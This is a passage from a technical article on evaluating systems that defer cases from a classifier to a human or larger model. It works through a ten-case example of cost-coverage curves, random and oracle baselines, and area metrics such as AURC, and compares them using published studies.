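| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 (D) | 0.1 (C) | 0.30 | 0.1 (F) |
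| 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 (F) | 0.1 (G) | 0.28 | 0.1 (G) |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.2 (G) | 0.1 (H) | 0.26 | 0.1 (H) |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 (H) | 0.1 (I) | 0.24 | 0.1 (I) |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 (I) | 0.1 (J) | 0.22 | 0.1 (J) |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.2 (J) | 0.2 (E) | 0.20 | 0.2 (E) |

On a plot with coverage on the horizontal axis, the table's entries appear from right to left. Every curve has the same two endpoints, because the order in which cases are deferred doesn't matter when the human gets none of them or all of them.

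The confidence score defers C first, but the human gets C wrong too. Its fourth deferral, E, replaces a right answer with a wrong one and raises the cost back to 0.3. Its cost never falls below 0.2, the cost of the human alone. With the expert-aware score, deferring F gains nothing, but A, B and D are all deferred within the first four steps and E is deferred last. From coverage 0.6 down to 0.1, its cost is half that of the human alone.

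If B and E had tied on the confidence score, the cost at coverage 0.7 would be 0.2 with B first and 0.4 with E first. The straight line across the tie gives 0.3.

We can also fix the cost and compare how many deferrals each score needs to reach it. Both scores reach 0.2 with three deferrals, but only the expert-aware score reaches 0.1. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, made this kind of comparison for a small language model that defers to a larger one, using the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an older model family. Their score combined signals from inside the small model with a prediction of the large model's confidence. On hard science exam questions, it needed to defer 8.6% of the questions to match the accuracy that plain confidence reached by deferring 20%. On yes-or-no questions, it needed 14.1% to match plain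 confidence at 20% and 15.1% to match it at 40%, so raising the deferral rate from 20% to 40% probably improved plain confidence's accuracy very little on those questions.

### The random line

If the system picks the k deferred cases at random, each deferral gains the average over all cases, which is the machine-only cost M minus the human-only cost H. The expected cost is therefore

C(k) = M − (k/n) · (M − H)

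Random deferral gives, on average, a straight line between the two ends of the curve, even if some errors cost more than others. In the example, M is 0.4 and H is 0.2, and each random deferral lowers the cost by 0.02 on average.

A single random order will not follow the line exactly. With five of the ten cases deferred, the expected number of errors is 3, with a standard deviation of 1, so a cost of 0.2 or 0.4 at that coverage would not be unusual. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, the standard deviation of the cost at coverage 0.5 falls from 0.1 to about 0.01.

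Where a curve lies above the random line, the deferred cases have a lower average gain than the whole test set, so deferring cases at random would have been better on average. At coverage 0.9, the confidence score has a cost of 0.40, compared with 0.38 on the random line. Only one case is deferred at that point, so the difference could be bad luck. A long stretch above the line in a large test set means that the score ranks cases the wrong way round, as it did with the blurred and sharp X-rays earlier. In that example, the classifier alone made 60 errors and the radiologist alone would have made 55. Deferring a random half of the cases would therefore give 57.5 errors on average, but deferring the half with the lowest confidence gave 70.

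Reversing a bad deferral order rotates its curve 180° about the midpoint of the random line. The reversed order costs M + H − C(n − k) after k deferrals, so every point above the line becomes a point below it. Deferring the sharp X-rays therefore gives 60 + 55 − 70 = 45 errors.

Comparing a curve with the random line shows whether the system defers cases in a better order than chance, but not whether deferring is worthwhile. If the human is much better than the machine, even a curve above the line can be well below the machine-only cost. If the human is worse than the machine, the line rises as the human takes more cases, so a system can beat the line and still do worse than the machine alone.

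### The oracle curve and why it is convex

The oracle curve comes from sorting the cases by their true gains. With equal error costs, the oracle first defers the cases that only the human gets right, then those that both get right or both get wrong, and finally those that only the machine gets right. Warren and Dras define their oracle in the same three stages and use it as an upper bound on accuracy at each deferral rate.

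Drawing this curve requires only the machine's error rate M, the share u of cases that only the human gets right, and the share v that only the machine gets right. As the deferral rate rises from 0 to u, the cost falls from M to M − u. It then stays level until the last v of the cases, over which it rises to M − u + v, the human's error rate H. In the example, u is 0.3 and v is 0.1. The lowest cost, 0.1, is the share of cases that both get wrong, since no way of dividing the work can fix those.

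This minimum depends on how many errors the machine and the human share, which their error rates alone do not determine. If both of the human's errors were among the machine's four, the oracle curve would never fall below 0.2, and if they shared none, it would reach 0.

A curve is convex if a straight line between any two of its points never falls below it. The oracle curve is convex because its gains are sorted from largest to smallest. Each drop is therefore no larger than the one before, and once the gains turn negative, each rise is at least as steep as the last. Yu and colleagues prove this for expected savings after the review fee, so the best curve a system can expect to achieve without knowing the answers is also convex.

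In their version, k is the maximum number of reviews, so the system stops when further reviews would not lower the cost, and the cost never rises. Under that rule, the oracle in the example would not defer E, and its cost would stay at 0.1 to the end. When Yu and colleagues compared real scores, they forced exactly k reviews, and the costs rose as well as fell. Forcing exactly k deferrals shows the cost when the human has to take a fixed share of the work.

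Real scores often produce curves that are not convex. The confidence score's cost stays level, drops twice, rises and drops again. Where the curve lies above the straight line between two of its points, the developer can lower the expected cost by choosing at random between the two thresholds. For example, the system could defer each of the three cases with the highest confidence scores, C, A and B, with probability one third. It would then defer one case on average at an expected cost of 0.33, compared with 0.40 for always deferring C. This result lies on the straight line between the points at coverage 1 and coverage 0.7. Neighbouring points on any cost-coverage curve can be joined by straight lines for the same reason.

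Some papers draw the ideal curve differently. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr et al., 2025) studies small models that defer to large ones and assumes that the small model also makes every mistake the large one makes. Its ideal system defers the small model's mistakes first and can at best equal the large model's accuracy. The assumption may be reasonable for two models of different sizes, but it is a poor one when a human and a machine have different strengths. For the ten cases, an ideal curve drawn this way would stop at 0.2 because it allows for no case like E, and the expert-aware score would beat it.

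A real score can seldom reach the true oracle either, because the oracle uses the correct answers. Jitkrittum and colleagues drew oracle curves for a general image classifier that could defer to a network trained only on dogs, and deferring based on the classifier's confidence fell well short of them. Part of the shortfall was avoidable. Low confidence systematically overestimated the chance that the general classifier was wrong and the specialist right, and a score that accounted for whether the image showed a dog could have corrected for this.

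But a system may be unable to match the oracle, even with the best possible score. Suppose it cannot tell 100 X-rays apart, and the classifier and the radiologist are each wrong on 20% of them, independently. Both are wrong on about 4, so the oracle curve falls to about 0.04. The system's expected cost is 0.2 at every coverage, whichever score it uses.

### Why the best point is often inside

The curve falls when the human handles the next deferred case better than the machine would, and rises when the machine would handle it better. If each does better on some cases and the score roughly separates the two groups, the curve is U-shaped, with the lowest cost somewhere between machine only and human only.

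Mozannar and colleagues plotted accuracy against coverage for their datasets with human answers, and the methods were often most accurate at a coverage well away from both 0 and 1. The best coverage also differed between methods on the same dataset, so comparing them all at one fixed coverage would have favoured some over others.

The expert-aware curve in the example has this shape, with a long flat bottom. All points on the flat part have the same cost, but the human decides four cases at coverage 0.6 and nine at coverage 0.1. If each human review adds any fee, the point at coverage 0.6 is the cheapest of these.

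The confidence curve comes from the same machine and human but is not U-shaped. Its order puts E before D, so by the time the human has corrected all the machine's correctable errors, the human has also added one. The human and the machine may therefore have complementary strengths even when a curve has no interior minimum, because the score may not separate the cases that each handles better.

### Moving a threshold or retraining

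The procedure so far uses one trained system and moves only its threshold. Soen and colleagues drew their curves this way, as did Mozannar and colleagues. The latter marked each trained system's accuracy with a large dot, then moved the threshold in both directions to get the rest of the curve. This method takes little compute and reaches every coverage. Because the machine's answers stay the same, one random line and one oracle curve apply to the whole curve. However, the curve also shows the system at coverages it wasn't trained for.

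Another way is to retrain with a different review fee for each point. Mao uses a cost function that allows this, with a separate fixed fee for each expert. The system should defer less as the fee rises. The developer finds out the coverage only after training, so the points can be unevenly spaced.

Varying the fee can also miss parts of the curve. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain why by turning each point of the curve into a line. A system with deferral rate τ and error rate E has a total cost of E + c·τ at fee c, which is a straight line when plotted against the fee. Each fee selects the system whose line is lowest at that fee, and some systems' lines are never the lowest. For the expert-aware score in the example, a positive fee below two thirds of an error selects four deferrals, a fee between two thirds and one selects a single deferral, and a higher fee selects none, so no fee selects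 two or three. In practice, retraining also changes the classifier, so the selected points need not lie on one such curve, but large jumps in coverage are still possible.

The third way is to retrain with a coverage target, for instance by solving the mixed-integer program of Mozannar and colleagues again for each cap on the deferral rate. This controls coverage more directly than a fee, though the share deferred on new cases can differ from the share in training. If deferring more would not reduce the training error, the solution can defer fewer cases than the cap allows, so raising the cap further may add no new points to the curve.

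Retraining lets the classifier adapt to the cases it will keep, which moving a threshold cannot do. In Mozannar and Sontag's example with two groups, the linear classifier would still be a compromise between them if only the threshold moved.

But retraining also changes how well the machine performs alone. Rabanser and colleagues fine-tuned small models to be unsure when they were wrong, using a setting that controlled the strength of this training. Stronger settings brought the accuracy curve closer to its ideal but generally made the small model less accurate alone. Each retrained system therefore has its own machine-only cost, which gives it its own random line and oracle curve. When a curve's points come from different systems, a low curve may reflect better classifiers as well as better choices of which cases to defer.

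## What does the area under the curve reward?

The area under a cost-coverage curve is the curve's average height, because the coverage axis runs from 0 to 1. It has the same units as the system cost, so if all errors count equally, an area of 0.17 means an average error rate of 17% across all coverage levels. Writing the area as a sum over the deferred cases shows what raises and lowers it. This derivation and any later ones without a cited source are our own.

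### How much each deferral counts

The trapezoid rule cuts the region under the curve into n strips, each 1/n wide, and takes the mean of a strip's two edges as its height. The inner points belong to two strips and the endpoints to one, so

Area = (1/n) · [ C(0)/2 + C(1) + … + C(n − 1) + C(n)/2 ]

In *Learning to Defer with Better Features*, Ponomarev and Agafonov apply the same rule to a curve of accuracy against coverage, so a larger area is better there.

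The gain on the ith deferred case, g(i), lowers the curve by g(i)/n at C(i) and at every later point. Of these points, n − i count fully and the last one counts half. If M is the cost of the machine alone, then

Area = M − (1/n) · Σ g(i) · (1 − (i − ½)/n)

The area under the curve is the machine-only cost minus a weighted sum of the gains from each deferral, with earlier deferrals weighted more heavily. With ten cases, the weights fall from 0.95 to 0.05 in steps of 0.1, so a gain counts nineteen times as much in first place as in last. A harmful deferral has a negative gain, so it raises the area, but it does so least when it comes last. Every order includes it, because the human decides every case at coverage 0.

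In the ten-case example, the human corrects the machine on A, B and D and spoils its right answer on E. The confidence score defers A, B and D in second, third and fifth place and E in fourth. The expert-aware score defers them in first, third and fourth place and E in last. The areas are:

- Oracle: 0.4 − (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.75 − 0.05)/10 = 0.15
- Expert-aware: 0.4 − (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.65 − 0.05)/10 = 0.17
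- Confidence: 0.4 − (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.55 − 0.65)/10 = 0.25

The two scores differ by 0.08, and 0.06 of that comes from the position of E. Deferring by the confidence score sends the machine's correctable errors to the human almost as early as deferring by the expert-aware score does. It does worse mainly because it also sends over E, which the human gets wrong.

### Endpoints and ordering

Deferring at random gives a straight line on average, so its area is the mean of the two endpoints, (M + H)/2, where H is the cost of the human alone. In the example this is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.30. We can separate this part from the rest of the formula:

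Area = (M + H)/2 − (1/n) · Σ g(i) · ((n + 1)/2 − i)/n

The first term depends only on how well the machine and the human each perform alone, while the sum depends on the order. The sum's weights are positive in the first half of the order, negative in the second half, and add up to zero, so the sum is large when the gains come early. It is 0.05 for the confidence score, 0.13 for the expert-aware score and 0.15 for the oracle.

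The confidence score's advantage of 0.05 over a random order could easily be luck, because the area has a standard deviation of about 0.057 over all possible orders of the ten cases. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, the standard deviation would be about 0.005, and the same advantage would be very convincing.

A better machine or a better human lowers the first term, even if cases are deferred at random. Suppose the hospital bought a classifier that was wrong on two of the ten cases instead of four. Deferring at random would then give an area of 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 that the confidence score achieves with the old classifier.

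Warren and Dras warn that the absolute values of their areas depend on the accuracies of their two language models, and that the areas are mostly useful for ranking methods. They plot accuracy, so a higher area is better. Choosing between the two models at random gave an area of 0.825 on easy science questions, while the best method on any of the other four question sets reached only 0.789. An area from one dataset is therefore very weak evidence of how good the deferral is unless it is reported with the area for random choice.

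Small differences in area can still matter in practice. On the hard science questions, the area was 0.708 for plain confidence and 0.722 for the method that also predicts the large model's confidence, but the second method needed to defer only 8.6% of the questions to match plain confidence at 20%.

The endpoints can also differ between methods on the same dataset. Ponomarev and Agafonov tested whether a rejector works better with signals from an image classifier's inner layers instead of only its final outputs. On photographs of galaxies, the inner layers mostly gave larger areas, and the final outputs gave the smallest. But the small network they trained to defer also supplied the machine's answers, so richer inputs could have made it a better classifier, a better rejector or both. The area does not separate these effects. Knowing each version's machine-only accuracy would help separate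 them, because each extra point of that accuracy adds half a point to the random area.

### Why a flat review fee cancels

If each review costs a fee c, the total cost after k deferrals is C(k) + c·k/n. The deferral rate k/n averages ½ over the curve, so the fee adds c/2 to the area regardless of the order in which cases are deferred. If the fee is a tenth of the cost of an error, each of the four areas in the example rises by 0.05, from 0.15, 0.17, 0.25 and 0.30 to 0.20, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.35.

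The full area gives no credit for using fewer human hours, because it covers every deferral rate from 0 to 1 and so has every system use the human for half of the cases on average. It does reward an order of deferral that gets more out of each early review. But if a developer plans to run one system at 10% deferral and another at 60%, the two areas do not reflect the difference in workload. The review fee cancels out of the comparison only if it is the same for every case. If some cases take longer to review than others, the order of deferral affects the fees too.

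A different average does reward using fewer reviews. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe a *cost-risk curve*, which plots the lowest total cost a system can reach against the fee. The developer knows the fee and picks the best deferral rate for it. Averaging over fees from zero to the cost of one error gives an area of 0.25 for the oracle, 0.28 for the expert-aware score and 0.33 for the confidence score. The order is the same as before, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.08 to 0.05 because neither has to run at deferral rates unsuited to the fee.

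### Every staffing level equally likely

Suppose the radiologists available on a given day are equally likely to be able to read any share of the X-rays, from none to all of them. Then the weight on the ith case in the area formula, 1 − (i − ½)/n, is the chance that they get to that case, and the area is the expected system cost. Likewise, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) treats the area under the older curves that leave out the human as an estimate of expected quality when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random.

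Few organizations are staffed this way, and other staffing patterns give different weights. If the radiologist always reads exactly three of the ten X-rays, the first three deferrals have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. Both scores then have a cost of 0.2, although the areas under their curves are 0.17 and 0.25.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) provides an example, with a second AI model, Gemma 4 31B-it, in the human's place. The small model was right 92.7% of the time on its own and Gemma 87.5%. Deferring the least confident 10% of the answers raised the combined accuracy to 93.4%, better than either model alone. Deferring 50% lowered it to 87.7%, below the 90.1% expected from random deferral at that rate. Joining these two points and the two endpoints with straight lines gives an area of about 0.107, compared with 0.099 for random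 deferral. This rough estimate from four points suggests that the system would score worse than random deferral by area, because the area gives equal weight to deferral rates that nobody would choose with a second model this weak.

Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, make the general objection that averages of this kind hide the conditions under which one classifier beats another, which matters most when two curves cross. A developer who expects low deferral rates can average over part of the range instead, as Warren and Dras also do.

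### The link with ROC area

A similar result exists for the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a score separates two classes. ROC area is the chance that a random positive case ranks ahead of a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and ½ is no better than chance. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, studied what happens if the share of cases that a classifier labels positive is picked uniformly at random. If π is the true share of positives and all relative costs of the two kinds of error are equally likely, the expected loss is

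π(1 − π)(1 − 2 · ROC area) + ½

which falls in a straight line as ROC area rises. They explain it with a simple argument. Picking a random rate amounts to putting the threshold at a random case. If that case is positive, on average half of the positives rank ahead of it. If it is negative, the expected share of positives ahead of it is the ROC area.

Deferral fits this scheme if "positive" means that the machine is wrong and "labelled positive" means that the system defers. With a human who never errs, the only errors left are the machine errors that the system keeps. The calculation by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues includes the expected share of such missed positives, and with π = M it is exactly the area under the cost-coverage curve:

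Area = M²/2 + M(1 − M)(1 − ROC area)

Their loss also counts false alarms, meaning deferred cases that the machine had right. These deferrals do no harm if the human also gets the cases right.

A fallible human makes a second ranking matter. As before, u is the share of cases that only the human gets right and v the share that only the machine gets right. Let R(u) be the chance that a case of the first kind ranks ahead of a random other case, and R(v) the chance that a case of the second kind ranks behind a random other case. If all errors count equally, then

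Area = (M + H)/2 − u(1 − u)(R(u) − ½) − v(1 − v)(R(v) − ½)

In the example, the confidence score has an R(u) of 0.81 and an R(v) of 0.33, while the expert-aware score has an R(u) of 0.90 and an R(v) of 1. A score that only detects machine errors can do well on R(u) and still be worse than chance on R(v).

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also show that the right measure depends on how the user will set the threshold. They compared two models with ROC areas of 0.79 and 0.67. When the user matched the share of positive labels to the relative cost of the errors, the first model had the lower expected loss (0.188 against 0.248). When the user treated the scores as probabilities and set the threshold at that relative cost, the second model had the lower expected loss (0.231 against 0.328). Like the ROC area, the area under a cost-coverage curve depends only on how the model ranks cases, so it suits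 a clinic that decides what share of cases to defer. A clinic that defers whenever the estimated gain exceeds the fee also needs the estimates to be accurate, and the area does not measure their accuracy.

### Subtracting the oracle or dividing by the gap

Researchers have several ways of removing the effect of the endpoints. These are the results for the ten cases:

| Order | Area | Excess over the oracle | Share of gap closed | Improvement over random |
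|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Expert-aware | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 43% |
| Confidence | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 17% |
| Random | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0% |

The simplest adjustment is to subtract the oracle's area. *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (2023) does this for curves that leave out the human and calls the remainder the excess area. For a cost-coverage curve, subtraction removes the errors that no deferral order could have avoided, so an excess of 0 means a perfect order. The scale of the excess still depends on the dataset. Random deferral has an excess of 0.15 here, but it could have an excess of 0.02 or 0.20 on another dataset.

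Dividing by the gap between random and oracle removes the scale as well:

share of gap closed = (random area − area) / (random area − oracle area)

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) and *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) call this the *prediction rejection ratio*. It is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one and negative for a score that tends to keep the machine's mistakes. Both papers replace rejected predictions with correct answers, so the random line falls to zero. When the substitute is always correct and error costs are equal, the ratio is 2 × ROC area − 1, so it adds no information to the ROC area for detecting machine errors. With a real human, the ratio also depends on where the human errs. *ReDAct* (2026) applies it to AI agents that can defer to another model, but only up to a rejection rate of 50%.

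A flat fee of c per review adds c/2 to every area, so it cancels in both the excess and the share. Using either measure still means assuming that all staffing levels are equally likely.

The size of the gap depends on how often exactly one of the two is right. If all errors count equally, it is

random area − oracle area = [ u(1 − u) + v(1 − v) ] / 2

When the machine and the human rarely disagree, the gap is small, and closing most of it has little practical value. Ponomarev and Agafonov's classifier for CIFAR-10H was wrong on 5.6% of the images. If the annotators are wrong on about 5%, the gap is at most about 0.05, even if the classifier and the annotators are never wrong on the same image. Dividing by such a small number also magnifies chance differences between methods.

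The share of the gap that a score closes also depends on the choice of oracle. Rabanser and colleagues draw a kind of ideal curve that doesn't allow for cases like E. For the ten cases, that kind of curve has an area of 0.22. The gap would then be 0.08, and the expert-aware score would close 163% of it.

### Improvement over random, and deferring parts of a sequence

Some papers divide by the random area alone. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) does so for systems that produce an output in many steps and can hand over only some of them. In one task, a neural network starts planning a short route through 50 cities, and an exact solver can take over partway and finish it. In the other, a language model summarizes news articles, and a larger model can supply individual tokens (words or pieces of words).

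The areas are large because the horizontal axis of their curve counts deferred tokens instead of whole cases. The loss for routes is the percentage by which the route is longer than the solver's, and for summaries it is 1 minus a score for overlap with a reference text. We calculated the last column of the table from their areas.

| Task | Random area | Best method's area | Optimal area | Improvement over random | Share of gap closed |
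|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 306 | 271 | 0 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Summaries | 1,434 | 1,324 | 1,212 | 7.6% | 49% |

The improvement over random is larger for the routes method than for the summaries method, but the two tasks have different maximum improvements. The solver's routes have a loss of 0 by definition, so the improvement for routes could in principle reach 100%. For summaries, even the best possible system keeps most of the loss, so the improvement cannot exceed about 15.5%, and the method achieved about half of that. Dividing by the random area removes the units but still includes the errors that deferral cannot fix. The improvement also depends on the review fee. In the ten-case example, a fee of a tenth of an error lowers the expert-aware score's improvement from 43% to 37%, even though the score puts the cases in the same order.

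Rayan and Tewari's optimal system does better than an oracle curve allows, because it has the best possible accuracy however many tokens it defers. A real system that defers nothing is only as accurate as its first model. The true shares are therefore probably higher than those in the table.

Deferring single tokens helped, but methods that deferred whole summaries did no better than random deferral. Their improvement over random ranged from −0.3% to 0.4%, with standard deviations of 3 to 4 points over five runs. Single tokens work better partly because the small model continues from the token the larger one supplied, so an early correction can prevent later mistakes. The gain from one deferral therefore depends on the others. The trapezoid rule still gives an area, but the formula with one fixed gain per case no longer applies, and the effects of the endpoints and the ordering on the area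 can't be cleanly separated.

### The best attainable value

In *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions*, Ponomarev (2026) proposes an integral metric for whole deferral algorithms, meant to reflect how well an algorithm uses information about the strengths and weaknesses of both the model and the human. Ponomarev also examines the metric's best theoretical value and proposes an optimal rejecting algorithm. The approach ranks cases by the expected benefit of delegating them, so changing the coverage requires no retraining. It outperformed earlier methods in experiments on CIFAR-10H.

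A best value gives a reader something to compare a result with. For the area under a cost-coverage curve with equal error costs, the lowest value that any order can reach is

M − u + (u² + v²)/2

In the ten-case example, this is 0.4 − 0.3 + (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.15, as before. The term M − u is the share of cases that both the model and the expert get wrong. The squared terms arise because the curve falls gradually at one end and rises again at the other.

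This minimum requires knowing who will be right on each case. For the 100 X-rays that the system could not tell apart, the oracle's area is about 0.07, but every score has an expected area of 0.20 and closes none of the gap on average. A share near 0 can mean that the rejector is poor or that its inputs hold no information about who will err. Training a stronger rejector helps with the first problem, but the second requires better inputs, such as the patient's medical history.

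## What changes when the curve leaves out the human's answers?

A cost-coverage curve needs a human answer for every test case, and most datasets have none. Many researchers therefore count only the machine's errors on the cases it keeps, which gives the selective risk. The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) averages it over all coverage levels:

selective risk at coverage k/n = (machine errors among the k cases kept) / k

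AURC = (1/n) · Σ (selective risk at coverage k/n), for k from 1 to n

A smaller area under the selective risk curve is better, as with the cost-coverage curve. But selective risk is averaged over only the cases kept, while the system cost is averaged over all n cases and includes the human's errors.

The two areas can rank the same two scores differently. In the ten-case example, the confidence score has an AURC of 0.129 and the expert-aware score has 0.156, so the confidence score is better by AURC. The areas under their cost-coverage curves are 0.25 and 0.17, so the expert-aware score is better by that measure. The confidence score removes the machine's four errors slightly sooner. But AURC doesn't use the human's answers, so the expert-aware score gets no credit for deferring E last.

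Random deferral now gives a flat line, at 0.4 in the example, instead of one that slopes towards the human's error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, explains that rejecting cases at random leaves the selective risk at the overall error rate at every coverage.

Sangalli, Erdil and Konukoglu (2023), in *Expert load matters*, plot accuracy instead of risk and call the result the *confidence operating characteristic* (COC) curve. Its horizontal axis shows the share of cases that go to the expert, and its vertical axis shows the network's accuracy on the rest. If all errors count equally, the area under it is 1 − AURC, or 0.871 and 0.844 for the two scores. *LxCIM* (2025) lists two more names for the same curve, the accuracy-decision rate curve and the accuracy-coverage curve. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve is abbreviated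 AUACC, but Zhang and colleagues use that abbreviation for a curve that includes the human's answers, so readers have to check which curve a paper means.

### Why researchers use AURC

AURC is attractive mainly because it needs only correct answers and a confidence score for each prediction, so a hospital can calculate it before any radiologist has taken part. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, add that the curve shows cost and performance in one plot. Each deferred case requires an expensive step, such as expert review, so coverage largely determines the operating cost.

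Ding and colleagues also show that AURC can compare models with different accuracies, where the ROC area for detecting errors can mislead. They took a network that was right on 95.3% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and changed some of its right answers to wrong ones, starting with those it was least confident about. The altered networks were never more accurate than the original at any confidence threshold, and were often less accurate. With 300 extra errors, accuracy fell to 92.3%, but the ROC area rose from 0.937 to 0.981 because the new errors were easy to detect. AURC correctly got worse, rising from 0.438% to 0.605%. Ding and colleagues also proved that, for models of equal accuracy, one model's ROC curve dominates another's exactly when its risk-coverage curve does.

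Part of AURC reflects errors that no confidence score can avoid, because at high coverage the machine has to keep some of its mistakes. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use this limit to rule out unsuitable models for diagnosing rare diseases. A model that is right on a share p of cases and answers a share c of them can't have an accuracy above p/c on those it answers. The best of eight small language models was right on 4.6% of ultra-rare diseases, so even a perfect confidence score would give it at most 46% accuracy at a coverage of 10%. For a large test set and a machine with error rate M, the lowest possible AURC is

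M + (1 − M) · ln(1 − M)

which is about 0.81 for that model.

*Excess AURC*, which Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced in 2018, subtracts this minimum, aiming to measure only how well the score ranks right answers ahead of wrong ones. Ding and colleagues object that excess AURC, like the ROC area, ignores differences in accuracy. Their figures support the objection. By our calculation, the excess falls from 0.33% for the original network to 0.30% for the one with 300 extra errors, so the worse network gets the better result.

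AURC remains common in medical research. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports it alongside the ROC area for detecting errors. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses it to evaluate a system that refers uncertain smears, but counts errors only on the smears the system keeps. That paper also warns that pooling the predictions from its five test rounds can give a noticeably different AURC from averaging the five areas, because confidence scores are scaled differently in each round.

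### Training a network on the area

Sangalli and colleagues turned the COC area into a training objective, the negative logarithm of the area. Like the error count, the area changes in jumps, so they first made it smooth in two steps:

1. They replaced each confidence value in a training batch with a narrow bell curve and added the curves together. This gives a smooth estimate of how many cases lie below any threshold.
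2. They replaced "right or wrong" with the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Otherwise, the images that the network got wrong would have provided no training signal.

Training with the COC loss alone was very slow. This loss takes the logarithm of a sum over cases, so improving one very bad prediction hardly changes it. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, adds up a separate logarithm for each case, so bad predictions affect it strongly. Sangalli and colleagues therefore added the COC loss to a standard loss.

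They tested it on five image datasets, three of them medical. The table compares cross-entropy, focal loss (a standard alternative that gives less weight to easy images) and cross-entropy with the COC loss added. The last two columns show the share of images the network had to defer in order to reach 90% or 95% accuracy on the rest.

| Dataset and loss | Accuracy | COC area | Deferred for 90% | Deferred for 95% |
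|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 75.7% | 0.914 | 29.0% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100, focal loss | 77.8% | 0.939 | 24.7% | 40.5% |
| CIFAR-100, with COC loss | 78.9% | 0.945 | 21.6% | 36.7% |
| Skin images, cross-entropy | 71.6% | 0.898 | 43.5% | 56.2% |
| Skin images, focal loss | 72.6% | 0.905 | 40.6% | 53.9% |
| Skin images, with COC loss | 74.3% | 0.909 | 39.0% | 52.7% |

Sangalli and colleagues point out that the area alone doesn't show whether a gain comes from higher accuracy or from fewer deferrals. We calculated from their figures that the excess AURC on CIFAR-100 fell from about 0.054 with cross-entropy to 0.031 with the COC loss. The network therefore probably ranked its answers better as well as getting more of them right. But focal loss brought the excess down to 0.034, so most of that improvement didn't require the COC loss.

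Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, have since used AURC to train language models that state their confidence along with each answer. AURC makes a poor reward by itself because it penalizes wrong answers but gives no signal for right ones. Luo and colleagues instead give each answer a weight that grows with its confidence rank in the training batch, then add that weight to the reward if the answer is right and subtract it if the answer is wrong. This reward has the same optimum as AURC because the weights always add up to the same total. They report a better trade-off between risk and coverage than from training for correctness or for calibrated confidence, on both familiar and new kinds of tasks.

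Both methods train a model to be most confident where it is right, without using any information about where the human is right. In the experiments of Sangalli and colleagues, nobody classified the deferred images. Deferring 21.6% of the CIFAR-100 images gives 90% accuracy on the rest, but the whole system's accuracy could be higher or lower than 90%, depending on who classifies the deferred images.

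### Deferring everything looks best

When a confidence score is useful, the selective risk falls as the machine keeps fewer cases. In the ten-case example, the risk is 0 at every coverage from 0.1 to 0.5 with either score. A developer choosing an operating point from this curve alone would see no drawback to deferring nine of the ten cases. But with the confidence score, the system cost at that point is 0.2, because the human gets cases C and E wrong.

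In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024) object to AURC mainly because the curve suggests that the machine should always abstain. Their alternative, the *joint risk-coverage curve*, adds the doctors' errors on deferred patients to the model's errors on the rest. This is a cost-coverage curve with equal error costs. They also plot a joint F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found, so missed cancers and false alarms both lower it.

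They recommend summarizing each curve by a partial area, which is the area under the curve from a coverage of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 up to 1. This area is not divided by the width of the range, so the highest possible value for the F1 curve is 0.5 when the range starts at a coverage of 0.5.

Unusually, Konuk and colleagues had real answers from many doctors. Their dataset contains 17,119 ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. The correct diagnoses came from laboratory tests on the tissue. Sixty-six doctors, including 33 experts with more than five years of experience, assessed the ultrasound examinations, with about 14 doctors assessing each one.

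They compared seven ways of training a network and estimating its certainty. Every combination of network and doctors did better at its best coverage than the network or the doctors did alone, but the best coverage varied widely. For patients from the same hospitals as the training data, the joint F1 score with Stein variational gradient descent, which trains a varied group of networks together, peaked at a coverage of 0.6, with doctors handling 40% of patients. With temperature scaling, which rescales a single network's outputs, it peaked at 0.95, with doctors handling 5%. Sending more patients to doctors than at the peak made the results worse.

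The best coverage also changed with the setting. At new hospitals and with new ultrasound machines, the systems had to rely more on doctors to perform well. For images from new machines, combined systems still reached an F1 score about 4% higher than the network or the doctors alone, while using 75% less of the doctors' time. In a second arrangement, the network and a non-expert doctor both assessed each patient, and an expert made the final decision when they disagreed or the network abstained. The trends were similar, but performance depended less on the choice of network and coverage.

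The table compares AURC (lower is better) with the partial area under the joint F1 curve from coverage 0.5 to 1 (higher is better).

| Method | AURC, same hospitals | Joint F1 area, same hospitals | AURC, new hospitals | Joint F1 area, new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.079 | 0.394 | 0.092 | 0.368 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.077 | 0.394 | 0.092 | 0.368 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.076 | 0.393 | 0.100 | 0.364 |
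| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.080 | 0.393 | 0.102 | 0.366 |
| Stein variational gradient descent | 0.085 | 0.388 | 0.087 | 0.374 |
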